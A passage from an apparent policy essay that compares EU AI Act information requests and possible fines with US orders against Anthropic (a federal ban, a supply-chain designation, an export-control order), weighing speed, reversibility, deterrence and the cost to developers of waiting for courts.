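The AI Office appears to have gone no further than the information requests. Campaigners called for early penalties, and there is a reasonable argument for them. Developers will estimate their chance of a fine from how the office handles its first cases, so after a long period without penalties they could conclude that the risk is small. But they would conclude the same if the Court of Justice cancelled a rushed fine. Because the office must follow a formal procedure before fining anyone, a few months without a fine are weak evidence that it is unwilling to impose one.

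President Trump's reaction to a fine under another law may matter more. He threatened the EU after it fined Google €890 million, about 0.3% of the company's 2023 turnover. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover. A fine near that maximum could provoke him further, which makes the threat of one less credible.

European regulators may not back down in response to the threat to the EU. They had just fined Google, and dropping an AI case after a threat from Washington would invite the same threat in every later case. It is also unclear from the threat how developers will respond to the AI Act. An American developer might feel safer with the president on its side, or it might decide that answering a few questions is much less trouble than becoming the subject of a trade dispute.

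### Orders and fines compared

| Action | How quickly it took effect | Who bore the cost | Whether anyone undid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban announced on 27 February | Some agencies cut off Claude the same day | Anthropic, federal agencies and contractors | A court suspended it after 27 days and permanently blocked most of it after six months |
| Supply-chain designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld | Immediately, in early March | Anthropic and defence contractors | Still in force in late November |
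| Export-control order of 12 June | Within about a day | Anthropic and every customer of the two models | Access began to return in July |
| EU information requests of 29 August | At once, but without interrupting sales | Mainly the providers' legal and technical staff | Nothing to undo |
| A possible fine under the AI Act | After a hearing and a finding of fault | Mainly the provider's owners | A court could cancel or reduce it, and the EU could repay the money |

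The American orders worked within hours because officials acted before debating the evidence. This meant that a mistaken order could hurt the developer before anyone corrected it.

If a month off the market costs the invented developer $317 million, an 18-day shutdown from 13 June to the end of the month would cost it about $190 million. That is less than a fifth of the $1 billion it would gain by skipping its tests, so the loss would be too small to deter it even if shutdown orders hit every violator and nobody else.

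Cancelling an order may also not undo its effects, because customers may already have switched. Anthropic's partner on the Food and Drug Administration contract had switched before Lin suspended the ban. A fine is easier to undo, especially if the regulator repays it with interest, although the developer can still be left with legal bills and a damaged reputation.

A developer also needs enough money to last until a court decides. Suppose a small developer has revenue of $600 million a year, half of it from defence contractors that would obey a ban. It could probably survive losing about $22 million in revenue in the 27 days before a court suspended the ban. If the court took six months, the loss would be $150 million. A developer that couldn't afford to wait that long might accept whatever terms the government offered, even if it would have won in court.
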